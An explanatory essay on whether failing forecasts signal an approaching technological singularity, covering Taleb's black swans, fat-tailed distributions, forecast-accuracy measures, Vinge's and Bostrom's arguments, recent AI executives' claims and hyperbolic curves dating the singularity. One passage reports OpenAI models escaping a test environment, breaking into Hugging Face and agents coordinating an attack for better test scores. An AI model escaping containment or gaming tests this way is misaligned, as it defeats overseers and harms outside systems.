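# Rising unpredictability as a sign of technological transition, and black swan arguments about advanced technology

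## What counts as a black swan, an unforeseen event and a technological transition

Writers on the future of technology disagree about whether a more surprising world is evidence that a major change is coming. Some hold that when unforeseen events come more often, or forecasts fail sooner than they used to, a transformative technological change is close. Others borrow the idea of the black swan from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, and argue that nobody can foresee decisive technologies. A third group sees major events arriving at ever shorter intervals and extrapolates to a date for the change. And some forecasters find most technological change regular enough to predict from trend lines.

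A standard example of a technological surprise dates from September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". *AGI as a Black Swan Event* (McAleese, 2022) recounts that Leo Szilard came up with the nuclear chain reaction a day later. Atomic bombs existed within twelve years. One expert's error about one invention cannot show whether experts in 1933 were wrong more often than experts a century earlier. Nobody can settle that without first saying what counts as a surprise.

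### Black swans and their observers

Taleb (2007), in the *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly suggests is possible, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterward in ways that make it look predictable. His examples include the First World War, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the spread of the Internet and the market crash of 1987. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, a later and fuller text of the same prologue, Taleb adds that a highly expected event that fails to happen also qualifies. By that definition, the failure of a confidently expected technology to arrive could also be a black swan.

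Black swans are hard to count because people explain them after the fact. Once an event has happened, it is easy to find a causal story for it, and even an honest person may falsely remember having half expected it. Only a record made beforehand shows what people thought.

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey, which he adapts from Bertrand Russell in the chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*. People feed the bird every day for a thousand days, and each meal makes it more confident that they will continue. On the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, they kill it. Taleb argues that the past was worse than no guide, because the bird felt safest when the danger was greatest. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance that an unbroken run will continue, illustrates this. After n meals, it puts the probability of no meal the next day at 1/(n+2),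 which falls from one in three after the first day to one in 1,002 on the eve of the slaughter.

Taleb argues that whether an event is a black swan depends on whose expectations it is judged against. When a turkey is killed after being fed for a thousand days, the event is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake his readers make, and notes that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Similarly, the atomic bomb of August 1945 astonished nearly everyone except the people who had built it.

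People who use the term often forget this. Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, pointed out that the bank Société Générale was publishing a quarterly chart of "black swan" risks, although an event whose possibility the bank acknowledges cannot be a black swan, at least for the bank. (The same difficulty hangs over advanced AI, which people have been predicting for decades.)

A black swan can also be gradual. Taleb writes that technologies can creep up on people, and he counts the computer as a black swan even though its effects on society built up over decades without anyone noticing much from day to day. This is reasonable as history, but it makes the rate of surprises hard to measure, because a surprise spread over thirty years has no obvious date.

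The simpler notion of an unforeseen event, or surprise, works better for counting. An event is unforeseen if a specified forecaster or model gave it a low probability or did not consider it. Unlike a black swan, it need not have a large impact or be rationalised afterwards. Identifying one requires a forecaster on record and a probability threshold, such as 5%. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic power very nearly qualifies as a forecast of this kind, but he gave no probability.

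### Thin tails and fat tails

How surprising an extreme event should be depends on the distribution it comes from. Human height roughly follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has thin tails, meaning that values far from the average are too rare to affect it much. McAleese can say with high confidence that a reader he has never met is between one and two metres tall, but he could not give such a narrow range for the reader's wealth. Wealth, book sales and deaths in wars have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total.

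In a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread; for adult men's height it is around seven centimetres. A value more than ten standard deviations above the mean is nearly forty million billion times less likely than one more than five above.

A power law behaves quite differently. The probability of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x raised to a negative power:

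P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x above some minimum m.

With the exponent a equal to 2, an event ten times larger is only 100 times rarer. If losses above $1 billion come about once a year, losses above $10 billion come about once a century, which is well within the planning horizon of a bank or a government. The largest events make up more of the total when the exponent is lower. The largest 1% account for about 10% of the total when a is 2 and about two thirds when a is 1.1.

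The property behind this, max-sum equivalence, means that when a total is enormous, the most likely reason is one enormous term rather than many fairly large ones. McAleese overstates it by describing the largest outlier as equal to the sum of all the other events.

Fat-tailed processes produce unprecedented events even when the process itself hasn't changed. With a tail exponent of 2, the largest value in a sample grows roughly as the square root of the sample's size, so a sample a hundred times larger will typically have a maximum ten times larger. Someone who watches such a process for long enough will see every old record broken, perhaps by a wide margin, and may wrongly conclude that the world has entered a new era. A regime change is a change in the process that generates the data, after which a model fitted to the earlier data fails, and a new maximum on its own is weak evidence of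 one.

An event is not a black swan just because it comes from a fat-tailed distribution, either. An insurer with the right power law for earthquakes does not know when the next great one will strike, but has allowed for it. Taleb calls such extremes gray swans.

### What "less predictable" can mean

In *On the Plumage of Birds* Taleb claims that the effect of black swans has been increasing since the end of the Pleistocene and began to accelerate during the industrial revolution. He also makes what he calls a bolder claim, that "the future will be increasingly less predictable", despite the growth of knowledge or perhaps because of it. His reason is that the modern world has more feedback loops, in which events cause further events, and that information now travels fast enough to sustain them. The mechanism is plausible, but the prologue includes no count of surprises, and Taleb himself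 warns there that a string of anecdotes chosen to fit a story is not evidence.

A count would need a sharper claim, since "events are becoming less predictable" can mean at least three things.

Rising unpredictability can mean that more surprising events occur. To test this, one would keep the same forecaster or model and the same probability threshold, and count the events each year that had been given a probability below it. One would also have to count the forecasts, because more forecasts can produce more surprises with no loss of skill. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to each of 200 possible events should see about ten of them happen. If there are 400 possible events, because there are more laboratories or more newspapers, the same forecaster should see about twenty.

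A simple count also gives a 4% event the same weight as a one-in-a-million event. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) suggests measuring the unpredictability of AI systems by degree, using Bayesian surprise, which is the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. The usual formula multiplies each hypothesis's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then adds the results. The surprise is 1 bit when an observer goes from 50% confidence in a hypothesis to certainty, and about 6.6 bits when the observer starts at 1%. A hypothesis nobody had thought of has no old probability, so the formula can't be applied to the events that Taleb cares about most.

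The phrase can also mean that forecasts of the same kind of event are getting worse. To test this, one would fix the type of question and the lead time (economic growth one year ahead, for instance) and track accuracy over the years. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

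Forecasts can get worse while surprises become less frequent. Suppose a forecaster answers every yes-or-no question with 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten. The average Brier score is 0.09, and one outcome in ten is a surprise, if a surprise is anything given a probability of 10% or less. Now suppose the world becomes harder to predict and the forecaster rightly lowers their confidence to 50% on every question. The score worsens to 0.25, but no outcome counts as a surprise. Someone who counted only surprises would conclude that the world had become more predictable.

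Rising unpredictability can also mean that the prediction horizon is getting shorter. The horizon is how far ahead a given forecaster can predict better than a simple baseline, such as "next year will be like this year" or the long-run average. To measure it, one scores forecasts made one, two, five and ten years ahead and finds where they stop beating the baseline. Repeating this for forecasts made in different decades shows whether the horizon has changed. One-year forecasts might stay as good as ever while the horizon shrinks from ten years to five.

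A shrinking forecast horizon is closest to what people mean when they say that forecasts now fail sooner. It could simply result from faster technological change. If technology moved twice as fast, a decade's worth of change would fit into five years, and a forecaster with unchanged skill could see only half as far ahead. In that case, the shorter horizon would be an indirect measure of the speed of change, and it would be better to measure that speed directly.

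Taleb's two claims do not correspond exactly to any of this. His claim that black swans have a growing effect is about surprises weighted by their impact, a measure that could rise while the number of surprises fell. His claim that the future is becoming less predictable could refer to how accurate predictions are or how far ahead they reach, and he does not say which.

### Transitions, singularities and a circular argument

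A technological transition is a change in technology large enough that relationships that held before it no longer describe the economy or society after it. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reviews a growth model by the economist Michael Kremer in which output per person stays fixed at subsistence, so more output means more people rather than richer ones. That is a fair approximation for much of pre-industrial history, but it fails badly for the industrial economies, where incomes rose for two centuries. A projection to 1900 based on this relationship and the data of 1700 would have been badly wrong.

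Nothing in this definition requires that the transition surprise anybody. A person with the right theory might see it coming, as the butcher does.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, applied the word "singularity" to the expected creation of minds more intelligent than humans, and other writers have since given it other meanings. Sandberg lists nine meanings, including accelerating change, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, and the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with identifying the three main groups in 1998. Bostrom called them Verticality, a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast; Superintelligence, the creation of minds beyond the human level; and Unpredictability, a point beyond which people can now foresee almost nothing.

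Any of these could hold without the others. Bostrom thought that molecular manufacturing without superintelligence would bring very fast progress but no singularity. Vinge, replying in 1998, agreed that there would be no singularity, but he expected progress to level off because of its own complexity. Vinge's two central claims were that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years' progress, and that the progress which followed would be qualitatively harder to understand. He treated verticality as a likely side effect, and he did not mean that anything becomes infinite. The *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* uses "singularity" for a place where some regularity is lost, which is close to the definition of a transition above.

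Bostrom was unhappy about including Unpredictability in the definition. He had already objected on a mailing list when another participant defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. In *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) replied that this definition makes the singularity relative to the observer. If he found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even amid explosive technical change. He proposed calling such a point "the horizon" instead. Black swans depend on the observer in the same way, since the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher.

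Some definitions of the singularity still include unpredictability. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists "inherent unpredictability" as the fourth element of its definition, and sensibly argues that one can expect profound changes without being able to say which. But this kind of definition undermines the argument that the singularity must be near because forecasts are failing. If the singularity is simply the point where forecasting fails, that argument only extrapolates from forecasts failing now to forecasts failing completely, which has no bearing on machines or economic growth.

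Combining the meanings does not help and can mislead. Suppose someone defines the singularity as superintelligence together with a sharp loss of foresight. They give superintelligence a 10% chance within twenty years and the loss of foresight a 20% chance, and they have no reason to think the two are connected. The chance of a singularity is then 2%. If foresight does fail, the chance of a singularity rises to 10% because one part of the definition has been met, but the chance of superintelligence is still 10%.

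Some arguments do connect superintelligence with unpredictability, but they start from superintelligence and conclude that it would be unpredictable. The usual one, LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis*, is that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be a superintelligence too. Yampolskiy, who offers a version of this argument as a proof, grants that it covers only exact actions and that outcomes may still be predictable. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not predict its next move, but they could predict that it would try to win. Even if superintelligence does make forecasts fail, failed forecasts need not point to superintelligence, because forecasts often fail for other reasons.

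An argument that rising unpredictability signals a coming technological transition is circular if it defines the transition as a loss of predictability. It has to define the transition some other way, such as by the arrival of superhuman machines or the breakdown of an economic relationship, and then show that forecasts fail more often before such a transition than at other times. Wars, epidemics and financial crises also make forecasts fail, and the more often they do so without a transition following, the weaker the evidence from a new run of failures.

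## The view that failing foresight is a sign of an approaching transition

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to a "singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". At least in Ulam's paraphrase, the remark is about the speed of progress and not about prediction. Vinge quotes it in his 1993 essay, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not machines more intelligent than people.

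Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, added the part about foresight, drawing on his experience as a writer. Authors of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and he reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon.

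Vinge expected other people to have the same trouble foreseeing the future, and he called these experiences "symptoms" that would multiply as the singularity approached. Comic-book writers were already worrying about how to create spectacular effects once everyday technology could produce anything visible. He also predicted that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until true technological unemployment arrived, and that ideas would spread faster, with even the most radical quickly becoming commonplace. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

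He based those dates not on the symptoms but on computer hardware, which had improved for decades along what he called an amazingly steady curve. So the best-known essay on the failure of foresight bases its forecast on one of the most predictable trends of its time. Most of the symptoms are about jobs and the speed of change, and only the writers' wall has much to do with prediction.

### The argument, premise by premise

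Vinge never set out failing foresight as a formal argument for an approaching transition. Someone who wants to use it that way needs something like this:

1. The world after the transition will be much harder to predict than the world before it.
2. Prediction starts to get harder before the transition, early enough for people to notice.
3. Prediction seldom gets harder in this way when no transition is coming.
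4. Prediction is getting harder now.
5. Therefore a transition is probably near.

Nearly all of Vinge's reasoning supports the first premise. Yudkowsky (2007) sorts ideas about the singularity into three schools and calls Vinge's the Event Horizon school. He separates a modest claim, that minds smarter than ours will make the future weirder than most science fiction, from a strong one, that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The strong claim goes too far. Even if nobody can foresee a smarter mind's exact moves, people who knew its goals could expect it to achieve them, a point made on LessWrong.

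But even the strong claim applies only once the smarter minds exist. If they arrive in 2030, it gives no reason to expect forecasts for 2027 to turn out worse than forecasts for 1997 did. Anyone who treats bad forecasts as a warning therefore needs a second premise, that forecasts get worse before the smarter minds arrive. Vinge didn't need this premise because he was predicting what would follow superintelligence.

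If forecasts have already failed, a future wall that nobody can see past is not the cause. Suppose the wall is at 2030. A forecaster in 1990 could look forty years ahead and a forecaster in 2020 only ten, so the prediction horizon would shrink by a year every year, much as the science fiction writers described. But nobody could observe this shrinkage in failed forecasts before 2030. A forecast made in 2020 about 2035 may be hopeless, but nobody can score it until 2035, five years after the transition. Forecasts that come due before 2030 are about the world before the transition, which the wall doesn't affect.

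The writers noticed early that they could not foresee the future past a certain point, because they had been thinking about superhuman intelligence and could not work out what it would do. An author who thought machine intelligence impossible would not have had this difficulty. It followed from the theory that such minds were coming, so it can't count as separate evidence for that theory.

Vinge's later work makes the second premise even harder to defend. In a talk, Vinge (2005) described a "hard takeoff", a transition that might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, like an avalanche or an earthquake. His 2008 essay *Signs of the Singularity*, excerpted in Gizmodo, describes researchers getting an experiment right and the result transforming the world within hours. Vinge (2010) asked whether people had learned anything since 1993. He thought they had learned nothing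 about the world after the singularity but might have learned something about the run-up, which he called "a more tractable question". Neither picture includes the long decline in foresight that the argument requires. A hard takeoff gives almost no notice, and in the other picture people understand the run-up better as it proceeds.

One model Sandberg reviews even implies that forecasts should look accurate until very late. In this model, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level, but people barely notice differences between minds far below their own. Progress therefore seems negligible for a long time, and then machines pass quickly through the narrow human range. Like Taleb's turkey, anyone who kept predicting "no real change" would have an excellent record until the surprise.

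The third premise matters because forecasts fail for so many other reasons. Suppose someone gives a transition within ten years a 10% chance. They think forecasts would be getting worse with 80% probability if it were coming, and with 60% probability if it weren't, since wars and financial crises can do the same damage. On learning that forecasts are indeed getting worse, they should raise their estimate only to about 13%. If forecasts rarely got worse otherwise, say with 10% probability, the estimate would rise to 47%. (The numbers are invented.)

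### What could make forecasts fail beforehand

Sandberg's definition of a "prediction horizon" allows the future to become impossible to predict because of either superhuman intelligence or rapid change. Rapid change can make prediction fail before any superhuman machine exists, so it is the obvious candidate to explain why foresight would fail ahead of the transition.

A late-1990s column in The Independent argued that the world was already close to the singularity, even without intelligent machines, because nobody could reliably predict technology a few years ahead. Its evidence is a thought experiment about travelling from San Francisco to Atlanta. Someone in 1700 guessing how people would make that journey in 1800 would have said by horse, and would have been right. According to the column, someone in 1800 guessing about 1900 would have given the same answer and also been right, but a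 forecaster in 1900 would have been wrong, having to foresee the car, the jet and the robotic airport tram.

The middle step is a mistake. A railway had crossed the United States since 1869, so by 1900 a traveller could have made the trip in days. The hundred-year forecast was therefore already failing for people in 1800, some two centuries too early for that failure to be a sign of an approaching singularity.

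Fast change isn't necessarily hard to predict. RedShark News' *Technological event horizon* argues that the point beyond which nobody can see is closer than ever, but concedes that more of the same, such as 16K video, is easy to forecast even when growth is exponential. Its best evidence that this point is getting closer is a problem with generative adversarial networks, a kind of AI system that produces images. In December 2019 the consensus was that the problem would take a decade or more to solve, but researchers had largely solved it by February 2020. Most writers don't offer a real surprise with dates, but this single case can't show whether specialists made such mistakes less often in 1990.

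Another way to fill the gap is to say that technologies interact. The Independent's columnist pointed out that hundreds of technologies can combine in millions or billions of ways, and RedShark News asks what happens when AI meets quantum computing. The number of possible combinations does grow much faster than the number of technologies. A hundred technologies make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, while two hundred make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, roughly eight times as many.

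Most combinations are useless, though, and a forecaster doesn't have to check each one. The number of combinations also rises smoothly, so it gives no sign of an approaching threshold. Sandberg lists one idea that would supply a threshold, the "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection brings larger benefits and more instability until a crisis changes how the whole system behaves. Someone who relies on this idea has to explain why the crisis would be a technological transition and not, for instance, a financial collapse.

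The most promising explanation for why foresight would fail before a transition is unequal access to tools. Before machines surpass humans outright, some people will already be working with machines that outsiders don't understand, and outsiders will find it hard to predict what those people do. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, imagined a society in which only people near the leading edge of technology could still understand the world, while everyone else felt technology's pull without seeing where it came from.

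Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes something close to this in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026). He recalls going on paternity leave in November 2025 and returning in late February. While he was away, the company released a new model, and some of his colleagues stopped writing code altogether and began managing the model's work. If a co-founder can be surprised after three months away, people who have never worked there will presumably be surprised more often.

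This mechanism has an advantage over speed and combinations, because the tools that puzzle outsiders are early versions of the technology that is supposed to be coming. It can also be tested. If it is correct, outsiders' forecasts should keep getting worse while insiders' forecasts hold up. If both groups' forecasts get worse together, secret or unfamiliar tools are not the reason. A widening gap would still not prove that a transition was near, since any secret weapons programme produces one. The tools can also improve foresight. Clark had an AI system read a few hundred papers and draw twenty graphs of AI progress in minutes. The same work would have taken him weeks.

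Brand also thought the prospect of a singularity was already changing behaviour in 1999. He said people spoke of the near future in months instead of years and treated what lay decades away as unknowable. This complicates all of these proposals, because if people stop trying to look far ahead after hearing that it's impossible, their horizon shrinks whether or not a transition is coming.

### The 1998 exchange

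In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from a group of writers and researchers, together with Vinge's answers. They most often attacked the claim that the future would be unknowable. This surprised Vinge, because in his experience people usually balked at the idea of human-level machines.

Hanson wrote that vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall. Vinge had compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson thought the comparison failed because people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and have sciences of language, logic and computation that apply to minds very different from their own. He granted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. But if the distant future has always been foggy, as Hanson's "as usual" implies, then being unable to see it is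 normal and isn't a warning sign.

Bostrom complained that unpredictability had become a mental block. He pointed out that the claim is very strong, because it means that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to steer events. He then named some things he thought people could predict. A superintelligence would probably colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, economics would help predict their behaviour. And unless somebody made a serious mistake, a superintelligence would have its creators' values, so people who knew who built it could predict a good deal of what it would do.

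Nobody can check these predictions yet, and the last one has a major exception. They still show that a person can reason about what comes after the transition, which is enough to answer the claim of total ignorance that Bostrom was disputing. They don't show whether foresight gets worse as the transition approaches.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, came closest to addressing that question. He wrote that every prediction has an observer who estimates particular quantities for a particular time ahead. He thought forecasts of population or oil prices might still be fairly accurate, but that such numbers no longer captured the progress of civilisation, and that nobody had a good model of what did. In his view, the singularity had already arrived for most people, and the future would remain about as confusing to them as it already was.

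Chislenko in effect accepts that prediction has become harder and denies that anything follows. If most people had lost sight of where technology was going by 1998, then losing sight of it was no guide to when superhuman machines would come. (He had stopped believing in a single point of dramatic change anyway.)

In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson and retreated to the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be "less knowable" than in the past. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described one possible mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a human's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because so much happened below consciousness.

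He also offered new symptoms to watch for that are better than the old ones. If the singularity were coming, the most effective research organisations would not have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Technological unemployment would be lasting, with jobs disappearing instead of moving to new sectors. Engineers would start to build very large computer systems by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", so within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems.

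Each of these would follow fairly directly from machines taking over intellectual work, and a war or a stock market crash would not readily produce all of them. In 2005 Vinge also named signs that would count against his view, including large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

Of the three symptoms, only the biological one involves unpredictability, and it concerns how a machine behaves rather than whether people can forecast history. It has also come true, though later than Vinge suggested. Clark describes present-day AI as "more grown than made" and says that even its builders do not fully understand it. This counts against the view that the run-up to superintelligence can't be foreseen, because Vinge foresaw an important part of it in 1998.

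### Announcements that the horizon has arrived

Since 2025 several leaders of AI companies have announced that the singularity is near or already here. Most of them are talking about speed.

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon". Taken literally, this would mean he could no longer see what was coming, but he went on to forecast systems that figure out new insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. He called progress "one smooth curve" and wrote that most of the path ahead was now lit. He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but the essay as a whole predicts fast and fairly regular change. The forecast for 2026 was right if, as the newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?* reports, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous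 mathematical question about the equations that describe how fluids move.

A month later Altman sounded quite different. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him as saying "No one knows what happens next". This statement describes unpredictability only in the present. To be a warning sign, it would have to include a comparison, such as that people in 2015 had a better idea of what would happen next.

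Clark has made the clearest claim of unpredictability, and he places it after the threshold, as Vinge did. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train its own successor without human help, and 30% for 2027. He calls what lies beyond that point a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". He bases the probabilities on trends. One is the length of the tasks that AI systems complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, which rose from around 30 seconds in 2022 to around 12 hours in 2026. In a lecture the same year, he speaks of "living through the singularity" and then lists dated predictions up to December 2028, which suggests he does not think the period before the threshold is becoming unpredictable.

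In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, he was contrasting the present with a decade earlier, when superintelligence had felt like a distant dream. His claim was about how close superintelligence is. He added that for the first time in more than ten years he was thinking about what comes next, so he evidently did not feel unable to see ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". Judging from that phrase, which The Week quotes in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he was also describing how close the singularity is.

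Elon Musk came closest to using surprises as evidence. He wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances in AI. One of the events under discussion was an attack in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* presents such incidents alongside Vinge's remark that the event that starts the singularity will probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

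Vinge's remark doesn't support the inference. Even if the singularity begins with an unexpected event, an unexpected event need not be the beginning of the singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face attack came from badly configured security. That may well explain how the models got out. But *Is This the Singularity?* also describes hundreds of agents then coordinating an attack to get better test scores, which bad configuration doesn't explain. This coordination ought to worry people because of what the agents could do and were willing to do, and it would be just as worrying if somebody had predicted it.

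Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares the moment of transition to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon and everything still seems the same as before. If the comparison holds, people living through the transition are badly placed to recognise that moment.

By contrast, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that every point on an exponential curve feels critical. Altman had described the curve similarly in 2025, when he wrote that progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. Seth's conclusion is sceptical. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, whichever year you start from. Any steady exponential growth therefore creates the feeling that a steep rise is about to begin, so people can't use that feeling to work out where they are on the curve.

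## The view that major events come ever faster towards a datable point

Seth's objection works because an exponential curve, which takes equally long over every doubling, looks the same from every point on it. Hyperbolic growth instead reaches infinity at a finite date. In its simplest form, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so the whole infinite series takes 200 years. Anyone who finds a curve like this in history can tell where they are on it and when it ends.

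Some writers believe they can date the point towards which major events are accelerating. Using history rather than forecasts, they list turning points, such as writing or the steam engine, notice that the gaps between them keep shrinking, and calculate when the gaps would reach zero.

### The population equation of 1960

The most famous curve of this kind describes population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in the journal Science, calculated that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. They used 24 estimates of world population up to 1958 and an equation that Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes in this form:

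dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

Here N is the number of people. If k were 0, growth would be exponential, and twice as many people would add twice as many each year. The best fit put k at about 1, so twice as many people add four times as many each year. The solution is then

N = C/(t* − t)

where t* is the date at which the population becomes infinite. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, sets t* at 2027 and C at 215,000 million. His curve gives 1.7 billion people for 1900 and 3.2 billion for 1960, both close to the real numbers. For 2020 it gives 31 billion, about four times too many.

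The usual explanation, which underlies Kremer's growth model, is that more people produce more inventions, which in turn support more people. According to Time, von Foerster meant the equation as an illustration that would get attention. He did not literally expect the population to become infinite.

The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), notes that von Foerster's curve was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. But the predicted day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

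Writers disagree about when the population left the curve. Korotayev says the early 1970s, and IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says around 1993. Both can be right, because the growth rate fell below the curve before the population did. On the curve, population grows at a rate of 1/(t* − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960 and 2% in 1977. The real growth rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, so the population got ahead of the curve. Growth dropped below the required rate in the 1970s, but the population stayed ahead for about twenty more years, so population size alone would have revealed this regime change two decades late. Willms found the population still ahead in 1994.

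The data never determined the date very precisely, either. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the equation, and a different exponent, which puts doomsday around 2100, also fits the data reasonably well.

### Two lists of turning points

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the time from each turning point in the history of the universe to the next. He called the result a countdown to the singularity, which he dated to 2045. One of his charts used a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks the singularity will not happen. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes collecting 302 events from various timelines and merging those that clustered together into 28 milestones. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and used the other 27.

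Another physicist, Alexander Panov in Moscow, independently drew up a list of twenty "biospheric revolutions". His list begins with the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, while Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it, begins with the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago. The two lists are most alike for recorded history.

| Modis's list, used by Kurzweil | Panov's list |
|---|---|
| Wheel and writing, about 2900 BC | Cities, states and writing, 4000–3000 BC |
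| Greek city-states and the Buddha, about 440 BC | Iron Age empires and new schools of thought, 800–500 BC |
| Zero, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests, about 560 | Start of the Middle Ages, 400–630 |
| Printing, the New World, scientific method, about 1460 | Printing and manufacture, 1450–1550 |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions, about 1775 | Steam, electricity and the telegraph, 1830–1840 |
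| Modern physics, radio, cars and aeroplanes, about 1900 | No entry |
| DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, about 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet and human genome, about 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc, global information networks, 1991 |

The two lists have much less in common further back. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov has seven, and few match. For example, only Modis lists the first flowering plants and the first orangutan.

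Korotayev analysed both lists in the same way. He divided one by the number of years from each turning point to the next, which gives a rate in turning points per year. He then searched for the end date that made a hyperbola fit these rates best. For Modis's list the result was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

and for Panov's list it was

rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01

The fit is extremely close. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, is 0.9989 for Modis's list and 0.9991 for Panov's, where 1 would be perfect. Korotayev had not trusted either list, because he had many complaints about the events and their dates. He became convinced because two people who shared no sources had arrived at nearly the same equation, with an end date that also matched the population curve.

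He also criticises Kurzweil for calling the trend exponential, since an exponential never reaches infinity. But the same trend can fit both descriptions. If each gap between milestones is the same fraction of the one before, the pace of change grows exponentially with the milestone's number and hyperbolically with the calendar date.

### What the equation implies

To find how many turning points fall in a given period, one adds up the rate over that period. Between a years and b years before t*, the total is

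C × ln(a/b)

so only the ratio of a to b matters. Each halving of the time left contains the same number of turning points, C ln 2. If C is 2, as in Korotayev's fits, about 1.4 turning points fall between 100 and 50 years before t*, and another 1.4 between 10 and 5 years before it.

This is too high as a count, though. Panov lists eighteen turning points after the origin of life and up to 1950, and in that time the years left until 2027 halved nearly 26 times. That is 0.7 turning points per halving, or a C of about 1. The error arises because Korotayev assigned the average rate over each gap between turning points to the gap's first year, when the rate should have been lowest. He notes in a footnote that using the middle of the gap brings C closer to 1.

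Even if C is 1, the curve gives absurd results near t*. The world would go through about eleven changes on the scale of printing or steam power between five years and one hour before t*, and infinitely many more in the final hour.

Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, takes the predicted date seriously, but not the idea that the pace of events will become infinite. He expects civilisation to reach a fork around the middle of this century, and thinks it will survive only if cultural restraints on violence keep pace with the power of technology. He writes that the economist Graeme Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil independently reached the result behind this date. Korotayev replies that Snooks never calculated a date and that Kurzweil never fitted a curve to find one.

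Panov calculated a date of 2004, assuming that each phase of history was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. Korotayev's method gives 2027 from the same list. Results from Modis's list are not much more consistent. Under his own exponential fit, a new milestone arrives every six days by 2022, and change becomes infinite within another year. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, put the singularity in 1981. The historian Henry Adams, who tried something similar in 1909, got 1921 by one calculation and 2025 by another.

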